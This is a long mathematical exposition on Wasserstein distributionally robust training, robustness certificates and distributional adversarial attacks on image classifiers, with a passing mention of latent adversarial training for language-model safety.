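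With a tolerance η, the published bound gains a term 2η/(γ − L_zz) outside the brackets and (2η/γ)^(3/2) inside them. The second term comes from cubing the displacement bound 5L0/γ + √(2η/γ). But the cube of a sum a + b also contains the cross terms 3a²b + 3ab², which the printed statement omits, so the published proof does not establish the stated bound. The sharper displacement bound L0/γ + √(2η/γ) repairs the theorem for every tolerance up to about 17L0²/γ, because the slack in (5L0/γ)³ absorbs the cross terms. No move can raise the objective by more than L0²/(2γ), so any useful tolerance is well within this range.

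### A sharper bound from gradients

Theorem 1 is very loose. In the running example it allows an error of 1.17, while the actual error is 0.0004. Comparing gradients instead of values gives a much better bound with a shorter proof. The proof starts from the equation for the worst-case feature, γ(z* − z0) = ∇ℓ(z*). If d is the displacement, the Lipschitz Hessian gives

∇ℓ(z*) = ∇ℓ(z0) + H(z* − z0) + r, with ‖r‖ ≤ L_2 d²/2.

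Substituting and collecting the terms in z* − z0 gives (γI − H)(z* − z0) = ∇ℓ(z0) + r. Multiplying by (γI − H)⁻¹ turns the gradient term into the Newton step and stretches r by at most 1/(γ − L_zz), so

‖z* − ẑ‖ ≤ L_2 d² / (2(γ − L_zz)).

In the example this is 0.00058, and the true error is 0.00041. If d is unknown, the earlier bound ‖∇ℓ(z0)‖/(γ − L_zz) can replace it, which gives 0.00081.

The gradient argument also gives a faster rate. As γ grows, d shrinks like 1/γ, so the new bound shrinks like 1/γ³, while the bound in Theorem 1 shrinks only like 1/γ². The Newton step and the plain gradient step differ by an amount of order 1/γ², so of the two bounds, only the new one can show that using the Hessian helps.

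The approximation is worse at low penalties. At γ = 1.1, the Newton step has length 0.351, while the true displacement is 0.463. An inaccurate search can also introduce a much larger error than the approximation does. At γ = 4, a tolerance of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.026, about 60 times the error of the Newton step.

### The surrogate as a gradient penalty

The same approximations give the value of the surrogate. After a move v, the loss is within L_zz‖v‖²/2 of its tangent. Adding that error to the tangent gives an upper bound on the objective, whose maximum over v is

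max over v of [ ⟨∇ℓ(z0), v⟩ − ((γ − L_zz)/2)‖v‖² ] = ‖∇ℓ(z0)‖² / (2(γ − L_zz))

above ℓ(z0). Subtracting the error instead gives a lower bound, so

‖∇ℓ(z0)‖²/(2(γ + L_zz)) ≤ φ_γ(z0) − ℓ(z0) ≤ ‖∇ℓ(z0)‖²/(2(γ − L_zz)).

For large γ, the surrogate is therefore the ordinary loss plus ‖∇ℓ(z0)‖²/(2γ), up to terms of order 1/γ². Training on it resembles ordinary training with an added term that penalizes a large ∇ℓ(z0). In the running example, the surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss by 0.0080, which lies between the bounds of 0.0057 and 0.0095. The leading term gives 0.0071, and including the Hessian, as ½⟨∇ℓ(z0), (γI − H)⁻¹∇ℓ(z0)⟩, gives 0.0079.

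Volpi and colleagues mistakenly print 1/γ instead of 1/(2γ). The calculation in their Appendix A.3 ends with the correct factors, 1/(2(γ + L_zz)) and 1/(2(γ − L_zz)), but the 2 is missing from the statement it is meant to prove and from the bounds in their Theorem 2. The printed upper bound is still true, but twice as large as necessary. The printed lower bound is false whenever γ > 3L_zz and the gradient is not zero. In the example, it is 0.0114, which exceeds the true increase of 0.0080. Replacing the inner search with a gradient penalty of the printed weight would in effect use half the intended γ.

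### Regularisation towards the true label's weights

Theorem 2 applies this expansion to a softmax classifier. Suppose the final layer has a weight vector w_j for each class j, and the model gives class j a probability p_j proportional to exp(⟨w_j, z⟩). The loss is −log p_y for the true class y, and its gradient in z is Σ p_j w_j − w_y. So, with the factor corrected,

φ_γ ≈ ℓ + (1/(2γ)) ‖w_y − Σ p_j w_j‖².

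The extra term pulls the probability-weighted average of the weight vectors towards the true label's vector, whereas ridge regularisation, a standard way to limit overfitting, pulls all weights towards zero. The extra term nearly vanishes when the model is confident and correct. In the running example, a two-class softmax with weights 1 and −1, the average weight at z0 is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762. This is 0.238 short of the true label's weight of 1, and the gradient has the same size.

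The theorem requires γ to exceed twice the length of the longest weight vector times the sum of all their lengths. For ten classes with weight vectors of length 1, that is 20. A lower threshold also works because the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the weight vectors under the probabilities p_j. This gives L_zz ≤ D²/4, where D is the largest distance between any two weight vectors. For unit vectors, this bound is at most 1.

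The penalty has a weakness that neither theorem addresses. Multiplying all features by 10 and dividing the final layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the gradient penalty by 100. The effect of a fixed γ therefore depends on the scale of the learned features. The exact gradient of the surrogate with respect to the earlier layers includes a term for how the moving cost depends on them, and this term rewards inflating the features. Volpi and colleagues omit it, which removes this incentive but means that their updates to those layers don't follow the surrogate's gradient exactly.

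### Can inputs produce every feature?

Both theorems assume that every feature vector comes from some input, which is false for images. Pixel values are bounded, and a continuous network maps a closed, bounded set of inputs to a bounded set of features. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that image and language models have only countably many possible inputs, because pixels take whole-number values from 0 to 255 and texts consist of discrete tokens. These inputs produce at most countably many feature vectors, which cannot fill even a line segment.

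Some architectures would fail the assumption even if inputs could be any real vector. For example, a layer that ends in ReLUs has no negative outputs. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) gives a less obvious case, a ReLU layer followed by a linear one. If all the weights leading to one output are positive, that output can never fall below its bias (the constant added at the end). With GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, positive weights also give the output a lower bound. In both cases, such weights occupy a positive volume of the parameter space. Checking a given network can also take a long time. For two-layer ReLU networks with one output, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm whose running time can grow exponentially with network size.

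Most language models use blocks of the form x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales its input to a bounded size. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that these blocks can produce every output if f is continuous. To reach a target y, one must solve x = y − f(LN(x)). Because f(LN(x)) is bounded, the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, so the equation has a solution by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In an experiment on GPT-2, gradient descent found suitable input vectors for all 45 target texts, including strings of random words. But the theorem applies to input vectors that can take any real values, while a prompt can only use the fixed vectors of the model's vocabulary.

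Fortunately, the conclusions need much less than the assumption. If z* itself is reachable, it is still the worst case. If the nearest reachable feature is a distance e from z*, its objective is at most (γ + L_zz)e²/2 below the maximum. By strong concavity, the reachable worst case then lies within

e × √((γ + L_zz)/(γ − L_zz))

of z*, or 1.29e in the running example. Upper bounds on the surrogate hold whatever features are reachable, because removing candidates cannot raise a maximum. The lower bounds can fail.

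### From feature movement to input movement

Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, the map from x to z(x). Moving a feature by d requires moving the input by at least d/K. If K = 10, the displacement of 0.067 in the running example requires an input change of at least 0.0067. The input change has no matching upper limit, because large changes to the input can leave the features unchanged. The displacement bounds therefore do not limit how different the worst-case image may look.

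The constant K links robustness in feature space to robustness in input space. The squared distance between two features is at most K² times the squared distance between their inputs, so the feature-space surrogate with penalty γ is at least as large as the input-space surrogate with penalty γK². If K = 10 and a model has a small feature-space surrogate at γ = 4, its input-space surrogate is also small at a penalty of 400, but a penalty that large allows only small movements.

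### Digits and driving scenes

Volpi and colleagues turned the surrogate into a data-augmentation method. In each round they trained briefly, ran gradient ascent from sampled images, and added the resulting images to the training set. For digit recognition they used 10,000 MNIST images, 100 training steps per round and 15 ascent steps per image. They tested the models on four other datasets. The table gives accuracy for ordinary training and for four rounds of augmentation.

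| Test set | Ordinary training | γ = 1 | Range over 11 penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3% | 33.5% | 30.4–34.6% |
| MNIST-M (MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds) | 54.8% | 58.4% | 56.7–60.1% |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6% | 44.1% | 41.8–45.0% |
| USPS (scanned postal digits) | 78.9% | 76.8% | 76.3–78.4% |

Accuracy on USPS, the dataset most like MNIST, was below the baseline for every penalty and number of rounds they tried, usually by one or two points. They suggest that worst-case training explores distant styles and covers nearby ones less well. In a separate comparison after one round at γ = 10,000, measuring distance in feature space worked better on unseen styles than measuring it in pixels.

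These results support the augmentation method more than the theory behind it. Accuracy hardly changed across the 11 penalties, which ranged from 0.000001 to 10,000, although the theory predicts very large differences in displacement over that range. The design of the search may explain this. The penalty has zero gradient at the original image, so the first ascent step is the same for every γ. At tiny penalties, the limit of 15 steps restricts movement more than the penalty does. At γ = 10,000, the search's step size of 1 overshoots unless the feature extractor shrinks small changes by a factor of roughly 70. Most of the runs were therefore probably far from an exact worst case, which is where the Newton-step formula applies.

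The other experiment used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated driving scenes, and a network that labels every pixel as road, car and so on. The score, mean intersection over union, measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Each model was trained on 900 images of one location in one condition, with one round of augmentation at γ = 1, and tested on two other locations in five conditions. Models trained on the highway scenes improved in all 50 combinations. The average score rose from 13.1 to 21.8 for the model trained on the highway at night, but fell from 20.2 to 17.9 for a model trained on the New York-like city in spring.

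### The objection that features move too little

Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, argue that the feature penalty defeats the purpose of the augmentation. It keeps the new examples close to the originals in feature space, although the aim is to imitate data unlike the originals. Their remedy adds a reward for novelty. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on the original images, and then search for the image x that maximises

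loss − α × ½‖z(x) − z(x0)‖² + β × ‖x − V(x)‖²,

where V(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction error is large for images unlike the training data, so the last term pushes the image away from them while the middle term holds its features in place. They also replaced the collection of models that Volpi's group combined with a single model, trained so that an update on the original data also helps on the augmented data.

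Adding the novelty term raised the Wasserstein distance between the original and augmented data from 0.032 to 0.078. Average accuracy on the four datasets of digits was 49.3% for ordinary training, 54.6% for the method of Volpi's group and 59.5% for the new method. Removing the novelty term from the new method reduced its accuracy to 55.4%, while removing the feature penalty reduced it only to 58.7%. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, accuracy at the highest severity was 56.1% for ordinary training, 58.3% for the method of Volpi's group and 65.6% for the new method.

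The ablation supports the objection, but the problem may be more about which direction the features move than how far. A smaller γ also lets features move further, and it made little difference in the original digit experiments. The novelty term rewards changes that the loss alone would not favour. It also means the objective is no longer a function of z, because two images with the same features can have different reconstruction errors, so Theorems 1 and 2 no longer cover the method. Qiao and colleagues state that the surrogate remains smooth in the model's parameters if α is large enough. But the novelty term can add upward curvature, so α may have to be much larger than L_zz, especially as they set β to 2,000.

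Their driving experiments also suggest that the original gains depended on a weak baseline. Volpi's group reported that their method raised the average score from 16.0 to 23.3 for models trained on the highway in spring. When Qiao and colleagues compared the same methods with longer training, ordinary training scored 35.0, the Volpi group's method 36.9 and the new method 37.5. A follow-up paper, *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021), perturbs the labels along with the hidden features and estimates the model's uncertainty about unfamiliar data.

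### Feature-space training in 2025 and 2026

Larger feature displacement is a poor goal in itself, because it can make a model perform worse. In *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*, Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026) compared nine ways of perturbing the internal features of an object detector, measuring displacement as a fraction of the feature's length. Their own method randomly shifts the phases of a feature map's Fourier transform. When they strengthened it, relative displacement rose from 0.158 to 0.534 and the detection score on unseen image styles fell from 13.7% to 10.4%. In a second test, on power-line images in rain, fog and snow, only two of the nine methods beat training without any perturbation. These experiments did not measure worst-case movement directly.

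Li uses gradient ascent to choose perturbations for each class, with a fixed limit on their length instead of a penalty, and a smaller limit at early layers. On four image benchmarks that train a model on several styles and test it on a new one, Li reports accuracy 1.8 to 3.0 points higher than with ordinary training. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it rose from 85.5% to 87.8%. In separate classification tests, perturbing a layer fairly late in the network worked best, and perturbing several layers at once added little.

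Searching a generator's latent space instead of a classifier's feature space avoids the reachability problem, because every candidate decodes to an image. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) uses this approach to train detectors of AI-generated images. Training on adversarial examples from the latent space improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators much more than training on pixel-level attacks did.

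Latent adversarial training of language models uses perturbed internal vectors that may not correspond to any prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses a version that perturbs the embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24. Many nonlinear layers follow these points, so the simple bound on L_zz for a final softmax layer does not apply. This version also replaces the penalty that makes the inner problem strongly concave with a hard limit on the perturbation's length. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the technique to statements from a personality questionnaire. The perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to keep disagreeing. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes latent adversarial training more efficient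 by not updating all of the model's weights.

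## Guarantees on the average loss under shifted data

A certificate is a computed upper bound on a model's average loss under any data distribution within a stated Wasserstein radius, including distributions on which the model has never been tested. The simplest certificate requires only the loss's Lipschitz constant, and the robust surrogate gives a tighter one.

### The Lipschitz bound

Suppose for now that the moving cost is plain distance instead of half its square, and let r be the average distance that the data may move. Every distribution Q within that budget of P satisfies

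E_Q[ℓ(z)] ≤ E_P[ℓ(z0)] + L0·r.

The proof uses the coupling that moves P onto Q with the smallest average distance. Each move raises the loss by at most L0 times its length, and the average length is at most r, so the average loss rises by at most L0 r.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives a condition under which no smaller bound holds. Features must be able to lie arbitrarily far apart, and the loss must rise from its value at some fixed feature at the full rate L0 over very long distances. The running example meets this condition because its slope approaches 2 in size as z falls. With all the data at z0 = 1 and r = 0.1, the bound is 0.127 + 0.2 = 0.327. Lowering z by 0.1 for all the data gives an average loss of only 0.153, but lowering it by 100 for a thousandth of the data gives 0.325, and moving smaller shares further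 brings the average closer to the bound.

A linear classifier with the logistic loss also meets the condition, and its L0 is the length of its weight vector w. Training it against the worst distribution in the ball is therefore the same as ordinary training with r‖w‖ added to the loss. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that other popular regularisers have a similar interpretation.

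Real features often cannot move that far. If z must stay between 0 and 2 in the example, the worst shift moves a tenth of the data to 0, and the average loss is 0.184. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derives a bound that accounts for such limits. It uses the largest rise in loss that any training example can undergo within each distance t. The lowest concave curve on or above these values, evaluated at r, bounds the rise in average loss. The bound is exact when all the data start at a single point, as here, but it can be loose when there are many starting points, because it treats every example as if it were the most vulnerable one. It does not require a finite L0, so it also covers losses such as the square root of the absolute error, whose slope is infinite at zero.

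If half the squared distance moved averages ρ, the average distance moved is at most √(2ρ), so the Lipschitz bound becomes the average loss plus L0√(2ρ). In the example, the bound at ρ = 0.00224 is 0.261, while the true worst case is 0.144.

For smooth losses, Gao proves that the worst-case rise is close to √(2ρ) times the root-mean-square length of the gradient. Gao bounds the error by 2L_zz·ρ, and applying the tangent bound directly halves this to L_zz·ρ. In the example, the gradient estimate is 0.143, and adding the error term gives a valid bound of 0.145. Without that term, the estimate is below the true value, which is why Chu does not count gradient estimates as upper bounds.

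### A certificate from the robust surrogate

Both bounds need constants that are hard to find for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues instead build a certificate from the surrogate, which their training loop already computes. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the loss never exceeds some M in size. Let P be the distribution that supplied the n training examples. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the worst-case average loss V(ρ) around P satisfies

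V(ρ) ≤ γρ + (the average of φ_γ over the training examples) + ε_n(t)

for every radius ρ and every model in the class at once.

The certificate increases linearly with the radius ρ because of the term γρ. The average surrogate accounts for moving each training example to its worst-case feature. Both terms come from the easy direction of the duality theorem, with the training average in place of the average over P.

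The statistical error ε_n(t) pays for that replacement. A fixed model would need only a small allowance, but training picked this model because it did well on these particular examples. The allowance must therefore cover every model that training could have picked. Its size depends on the covering number N(u), which is the number of losses needed so that every loss in the class is within u of one of them at every feature:

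ε_n(t) = b1·(M/√n)·∫ √(log N(Mu)) du + b2·M·√(t/n),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and b1 and b2 are numerical constants. The published formula has γ√M in place of the first M. The standard argument that the proof cites gives M, for a penalty fixed in advance, because two surrogates never differ by more than the largest difference between their losses. For a model with d parameters whose loss is Lipschitz in them, log N grows in proportion to d, so the error is of order √(d/n).

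### The achieved radius

The achieved radius, ρ̂, is the average cost of moving the training features to their worst-case values. Each surrogate value equals the loss at the worst-case feature minus γ times the cost of reaching it. Averaging these values and adding γρ̂ cancels the cost terms and leaves the average loss at the worst-case features. Those features form a dataset at radius ρ̂, so no smaller number could be a valid bound for shifts of the training data within that radius.

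In the running example, ρ̂ is 0.00224, the radius at which the duality bound was exact. At ρ = 0 the certificate is 0.135, although the loss without any shift is 0.127.

A small achieved radius ρ̂ means that the loss is nearly flat around the data, but also that the certificate is tight only for tiny shifts. Comparing two models therefore requires their certificates at the same ρ, and a larger ρ̂ does not indicate that a model is more robust.

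The certificate is invalid if the inner search stops short of the maximum, but it can be corrected when γ exceeds L_zz, because the inner objective is then strongly concave. If the gradient of the inner objective has length s at the stopping point, the value there is at most s²/(2(γ − L_zz)) below the maximum, and adding this amount restores the bound. After one ascent step in the example, the correction is 0.00011 and the true shortfall is 0.00010.

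Theorem 4 of Sinha and colleagues shows that the achieved radius, which is the average moving cost, is similar on training data and new data. It assumes bounded features, the smoothness conditions on the loss, and either a Lipschitz cost or a bounded Lipschitz loss. For one fixed model, the average moving cost over n examples is close to its average over P by the law of large numbers. The proof extends this to all models by using a grid of parameter values. Worst-case features move by at most L_zθ/(γ − L_zz) per unit change in the parameters, so the average moving cost changes little between neighbouring grid points. With d parameters, the training and population values differ by order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. A penalty γ close to L_zz requires a finer grid and weakens the result.

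### Shrinking the statistical error

For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples, √(d/n) is about 4.5. The statistical error then exceeds M, the largest possible loss, so Theorem 3 gives no information. Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may be too large for security-critical uses and suggest replacing covering numbers with finer measures of complexity.

Their test-set version avoids the problem. Duality holds for any distribution, including the one that puts equal weight on each test example. So for every γ and ρ,

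The average over test examples of the largest loss within moving cost ρ is at most the worst-case average loss over distributions within ρ of the test set. That worst-case average loss is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ over the test examples.

This guarantee has no statistical term because it concerns only shifts of the given test examples. It also covers an attacker who may move each example at a transport cost of up to ρ.

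A guarantee for P itself also requires a bound on the error of the test average. If nobody used the test set to choose the model or the penalty, Hoeffding's inequality provides this bound without a covering number. With 10,000 test examples and a loss between 0 and M, the error is at most 0.015M with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of parameters in the network. The objection about deep networks therefore applies to the training-set theorem but not to the certificate as a whole. However, if the feature in the running example can range from −5 to 5, M is about 10 and the bound is 0.15, about as large as the certified loss.

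Other researchers use Wasserstein balls to account for a limited sample rather than a shift. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn gave the first such guarantee by choosing a ball around the training data large enough to contain the true distribution P with high probability. With n training examples in k dimensions, the ball's radius shrinks only like n^(−1/max(2, k)), so halving it for digit images with 784 pixels takes 2^784 times as much data.

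Gao avoids this by requiring only that the true average loss lie below the worst-case average over the ball, so P itself may lie outside. Under conditions on P and the class of losses, a ball that lets the data move by about 1/√n is enough for every model at once, up to logarithms and an error of order 1/n. This is enough because the sampling error and the worst-case rise in loss both scale with the steepness of the loss, measured by L0 or the root-mean-square gradient. The result helps explain why robust training can improve performance on unshifted data. It does not replace a certificate against real shifts, because their size does not shrink as the training set grows.

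### Experiments with rings, digits and a balancing pole

Sinha and colleagues ran their experiments with the full squared distance, but converting to the present scaling leaves γρ, and hence the certificate, unchanged.

The comparison of ELUs with ReLUs uses points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, labelled by whether they lie more than √2 from the origin. Leaving out points between 1.09 and 1.84 from the origin creates a gap between the classes. About 70% of the remaining points belong to the inner class, so the worst shifts mostly push inner points outwards. Robust training therefore moved the decision boundary outwards with both kinds of unit, although only the ELU boundary was symmetric. Ordinary training and the fast gradient method, which perturbs each example with a single gradient step, gave uneven boundaries.

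For the ELU network, they also compared the certificate with the worst-case loss on test data. The two nearly coincided around the achieved radius, and the certificate was higher elsewhere. This supports the duality argument and suggests that the surrogate generalised well, but the comparison does not test the full theorem because they left out the statistical error.

On MNIST, they compared their method with ordinary training, the fast gradient method, its iterated version, and the projected-gradient training of Mądry and colleagues. To make the comparison fair, they set the other methods' perturbation size to match the radius their own method achieved. All the robust methods resisted projected-gradient attacks better than ordinary training, and theirs had the lowest error under both Euclidean and per-pixel attacks.

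They then attacked every model with the same penalties. The average moving cost differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was smallest for their method, which indicates a flatter loss around the test images. But small movement alone is weak evidence, as the running example with a weight of 9 showed.

The last experiment used a cart that must balance a pole by moving left or right. The cart learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. In the robust version, training replaced each new state with a nearby one that had a lower reward, with a penalty on the distance between the two. Both versions learned under normal physics and were then tested under changed conditions. Episodes ended when the pole fell too far, the cart strayed too far, or 400 steps had passed. The table gives average episode lengths over 1,000 trials.

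| Test condition | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

With a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity, both versions reached 400 steps every time. The robust version also learned faster under normal physics, perhaps because the perturbations made it explore more. The gains are large, but the experiment included no other robust method for comparison because a matching perturbation size was hard to define. It also didn't compute a certificate, so the results support the training method but not the guarantee.

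### Large shifts

The method lost its advantage when the perturbations were large. Sinha and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments at half the penalty, where concavity fails more often, and the differences between methods became less clear. Compared with methods trained specifically against per-pixel attacks, theirs did better on unaltered images and imperceptible attacks, but worse on large attacks, especially per-pixel ones. Lowering the penalty further gave diminishing gains against a fixed attack.

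They reply that large per-pixel attacks can make an image unrecognisable even to people, so resisting such attacks may not be the right goal. They still regard certified training against large perturbations as an important open problem.

The certificate holds at every radius, but a high penalty makes it loose at large radii. If the surrogate φ_γ cannot be computed at a lower penalty, the Lipschitz constant L0 can still bound it. A move of length d raises the loss by at most L0·d and incurs a penalty of γd²/2, so φ_γ is at most ℓ + L0²/(2γ) for any positive γ. Choosing the best γ then gives the average loss plus L0√(2ρ), which is the Lipschitz bound again, so certifying a large shift this way requires a network with a small L0.

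Fixing the penalty in advance has a related drawback. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a given penalty may be best for some radius, but not necessarily for the one the user cares about.

### From average loss to accuracy

The average loss can be low even when the loss on some examples is high. With 1,000 examples, a budget large enough to move every example by a distance d could instead be used to move a single example by about 32d, with the others left in place. The certificate does not protect any particular example from such a move.

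A certified bound on the average loss also limits the error rate. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is at least log 2, or 0.693, on every misclassified example, because the model gives the true class a probability of at most one half. The error rate is therefore at most the certified loss divided by 0.693. In the running example, the certified loss is 0.144, so at most 21% of the shifted data can be misclassified.

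Using worst-case loss to choose between models is risky. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that worst-case loss ranks models in the same order as worst-case error only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error, plus a constant for each label. For cross-entropy, at every positive radius, there is a dataset on which a model with a robust error close to 100% has a lower worst-case loss than a model with no robust errors.

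A model with a lower average loss can have a higher error rate, even with only two classes. Suppose one model gives the true class a probability of 50.1% everywhere, so it is always right and its average loss is 0.691. Another gives the true class 49.9% on 99% of the data and nearly 100% on the rest, so it is wrong on 99% of the data, but its average loss is 0.688. If both models' outputs are constant over wide regions around the data, small shifts hardly change either model's average loss. These models are artificial, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which, under their attacks, the network with the lower loss had the higher error.

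Researchers have therefore started to directly measure accuracy under distributional attacks. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use a first-order estimate like Gao's, which assumes a Lipschitz loss but not Lipschitz gradients. It implies that, when the budget applies to the average squared distance, each image should move in proportion to the length of its gradient. Their attack repeats such steps and projects the data back into the Wasserstein ball.

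The attack's strength depends heavily on the loss it maximizes. Maximizing cross-entropy wastes budget on images that the network already misclassifies, so the researchers designed a loss that is zero on those images. They tested networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks, with a root-mean-square movement of 8/255 per pixel. Average accuracy was 61.3% under their attack with cross-entropy and 45.5% with the new loss. It was 57.7% under a standard attack that could move every image by up to 8/255. Resistance to attacks with a fixed limit per image therefore does not fully carry over to an attacker who can divide the same budget unevenly across images.

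Bai and colleagues also derived a quick estimate of the accuracy that a network keeps under attack. Suppose the average loss is 0.4 overall and 2.4 on misclassified images, and an attack raises the overall average to 0.8. If the extra loss comes from turning right answers into wrong ones, the network keeps at least (2.4 − 0.8)/(2.4 − 0.4), or 80%, of its original accuracy. For one common architecture, the estimate took half a second per 100 images, while the standard attack took over three minutes. But the estimate is not a certificate, and it is reliable only for small shifts. When each image could move by 8/255, the estimated lower bound for some networks was higher than the accuracy measured under attack.

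Like the early finite-sample results, their out-of-sample theorem is too weak to be useful in high dimensions. The probability that its guarantee fails is at most K·exp(−K·n·ε^k), where n is the sample size, ε is the allowed sampling error in Wasserstein distance, k is the number of pixel values and K is a constant. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so even at ε = 0.9 the exponent is practically zero and the bound is uninformative.

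Bai and colleagues (2025) used the attack to fine-tune five RobustBench networks for up to 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data. Accuracy under the distributional attack rose by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Resistance to fixed per-image perturbations improved for the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell for the three that had used extra data.

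Those gains depend on the strength of the attack, and Le and colleagues have since built a stronger one. For each correctly classified image, the attack steps towards several rival classes until the predicted class changes, then repeatedly halves the last step to find a point just past the boundary. A linear program then decides which images to move, favouring those that need the smallest changes to be misclassified and leaving the rest unchanged. The table gives accuracy for one ResNet-18 per dataset, with a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

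| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.6% | 65.5% | 52.9% |
| Budget for each image, standard attack suite | 55.5% | 27.7% | 25.3% |
| Average squared budget, attack by Bai and colleagues | 46.7% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Average squared budget, attack by Le and colleagues | 25.2% | 4.1% | 2.7% |

Each accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better search could only lower the measured value. The earlier distributional attack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by 10 to 22 points on these networks, and the fine-tuning gains may differ under the stronger attack.

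## Guarantees for a single prediction

A model with a low average loss can still be wrong on any one example. A guarantee for a single prediction gives a radius around one input within which the model's answer cannot change. Attackers usually alter raw inputs, so from here on z is the raw input.

### The margin certificate

A classifier computes a vector of scores F(z), one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Let c be the predicted class at z0, and let the margin M(z0) be its score minus the runner-up's. If F has Lipschitz constant L, the prediction stays the same for every perturbation δ with

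‖δ‖ < M(z0) / (√2·L).

To prove this, take any rival class j. The difference F_c − F_j is the inner product of F with a vector of length √2 that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference changes by at most √2·L‖δ‖. It starts at M(z0) or more, so it stays positive. The same holds for every rival, so class c keeps the highest score.

For example, scores of 2.0 and 1.2 with L = 1 give a radius of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. No larger radius is valid for every such classifier. If the two scores are the coordinates of z, moving from (2.0, 1.2) to (1.6, 1.6) produces a tie at a distance of 0.8/√2. If each score separately had constant 1, the higher score could fall by the full length of δ while the lower one rose by the same amount, so the factor would be 2 instead of √2 and the radius would shrink to 0.4.

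Rescaling the scores does not change the radius. Multiplying them all by 10 raises the margin to 8 but also raises L to 10, so the radius is still 0.57. With two classes, the winner's softmax probability rises from 0.69 to 0.9997, so high confidence is not evidence of a large radius. For example, Brau and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24.

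With two classes, a classifier needs only one score f, whose sign decides the answer, and the radius is |f(z0)| divided by the Lipschitz constant of f. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this form and treats a multi-class problem as a set of two-class problems. For a deep network, the constant usually comes from multiplying bounds for the separate layers, which can make it far too large.

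### Local constants and training for margins

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave an earlier guarantee that uses only the slopes near the input. Let G_j(R) be the greatest length of ∇F_c − ∇F_j at any point within R of z0. The prediction cannot change within a distance of

min { R, min over j of (F_c(z0) − F_j(z0)) / G_j(R) },

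and one may choose the R that makes this largest. The proof integrates the slope of the score difference along the straight path from z0. The cap at R is necessary because G_j(R) does not limit the slope outside the ball.

Suppose the difference between two scores is z³ and the input is z0 = 1. This function has no finite global Lipschitz constant, but within R of z0 its slope is at most 3(1 + R)², and the best choice of R gives a certified radius of 0.22. The decision boundary is at z = 0, a distance of 1 away. The bound is loose because the steepest slope in the ball is on the side away from the boundary.

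An ideal classifier is almost flat inside each class's region and steep only near the boundaries, so a global Lipschitz constant mostly reflects those boundaries. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local constants were up to 8 times smaller than global ones. Their guarantee is exact for linear classifiers, but for neural networks they worked out G_j only for one hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with depth. They also assumed differentiable scores, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended the guarantee to scores that are only Lipschitz, which covers ReLU networks.

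*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) returned to global constants because they take little computation in large networks, and built the margin certificate into training. To train for a certified radius r, the method adds √2·r·L to every score except the true class's before computing the loss. The loss is then small only if the true class's original score exceeds every other score by more than the certificate requires. If r is too large, the loss is lowest when the model ignores its input. On a small image network, the method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02.

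They also proved a version for networks that end in a linear layer with weight vector w_j for class j. If K is the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, the radius against class j is the difference between the scores of classes c and j, divided by K‖w_c − w_j‖. This radius accounts for how similar the two classes' weights are, so it is never smaller than the one from the margin certificate with L computed as K times the norm of the last layer.

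### From the surrogate to a prediction

The robust surrogate gives a radius too. By its definition, within a distance r of z0,

ℓ(z) ≤ φ_γ(z0) + γr²/2.

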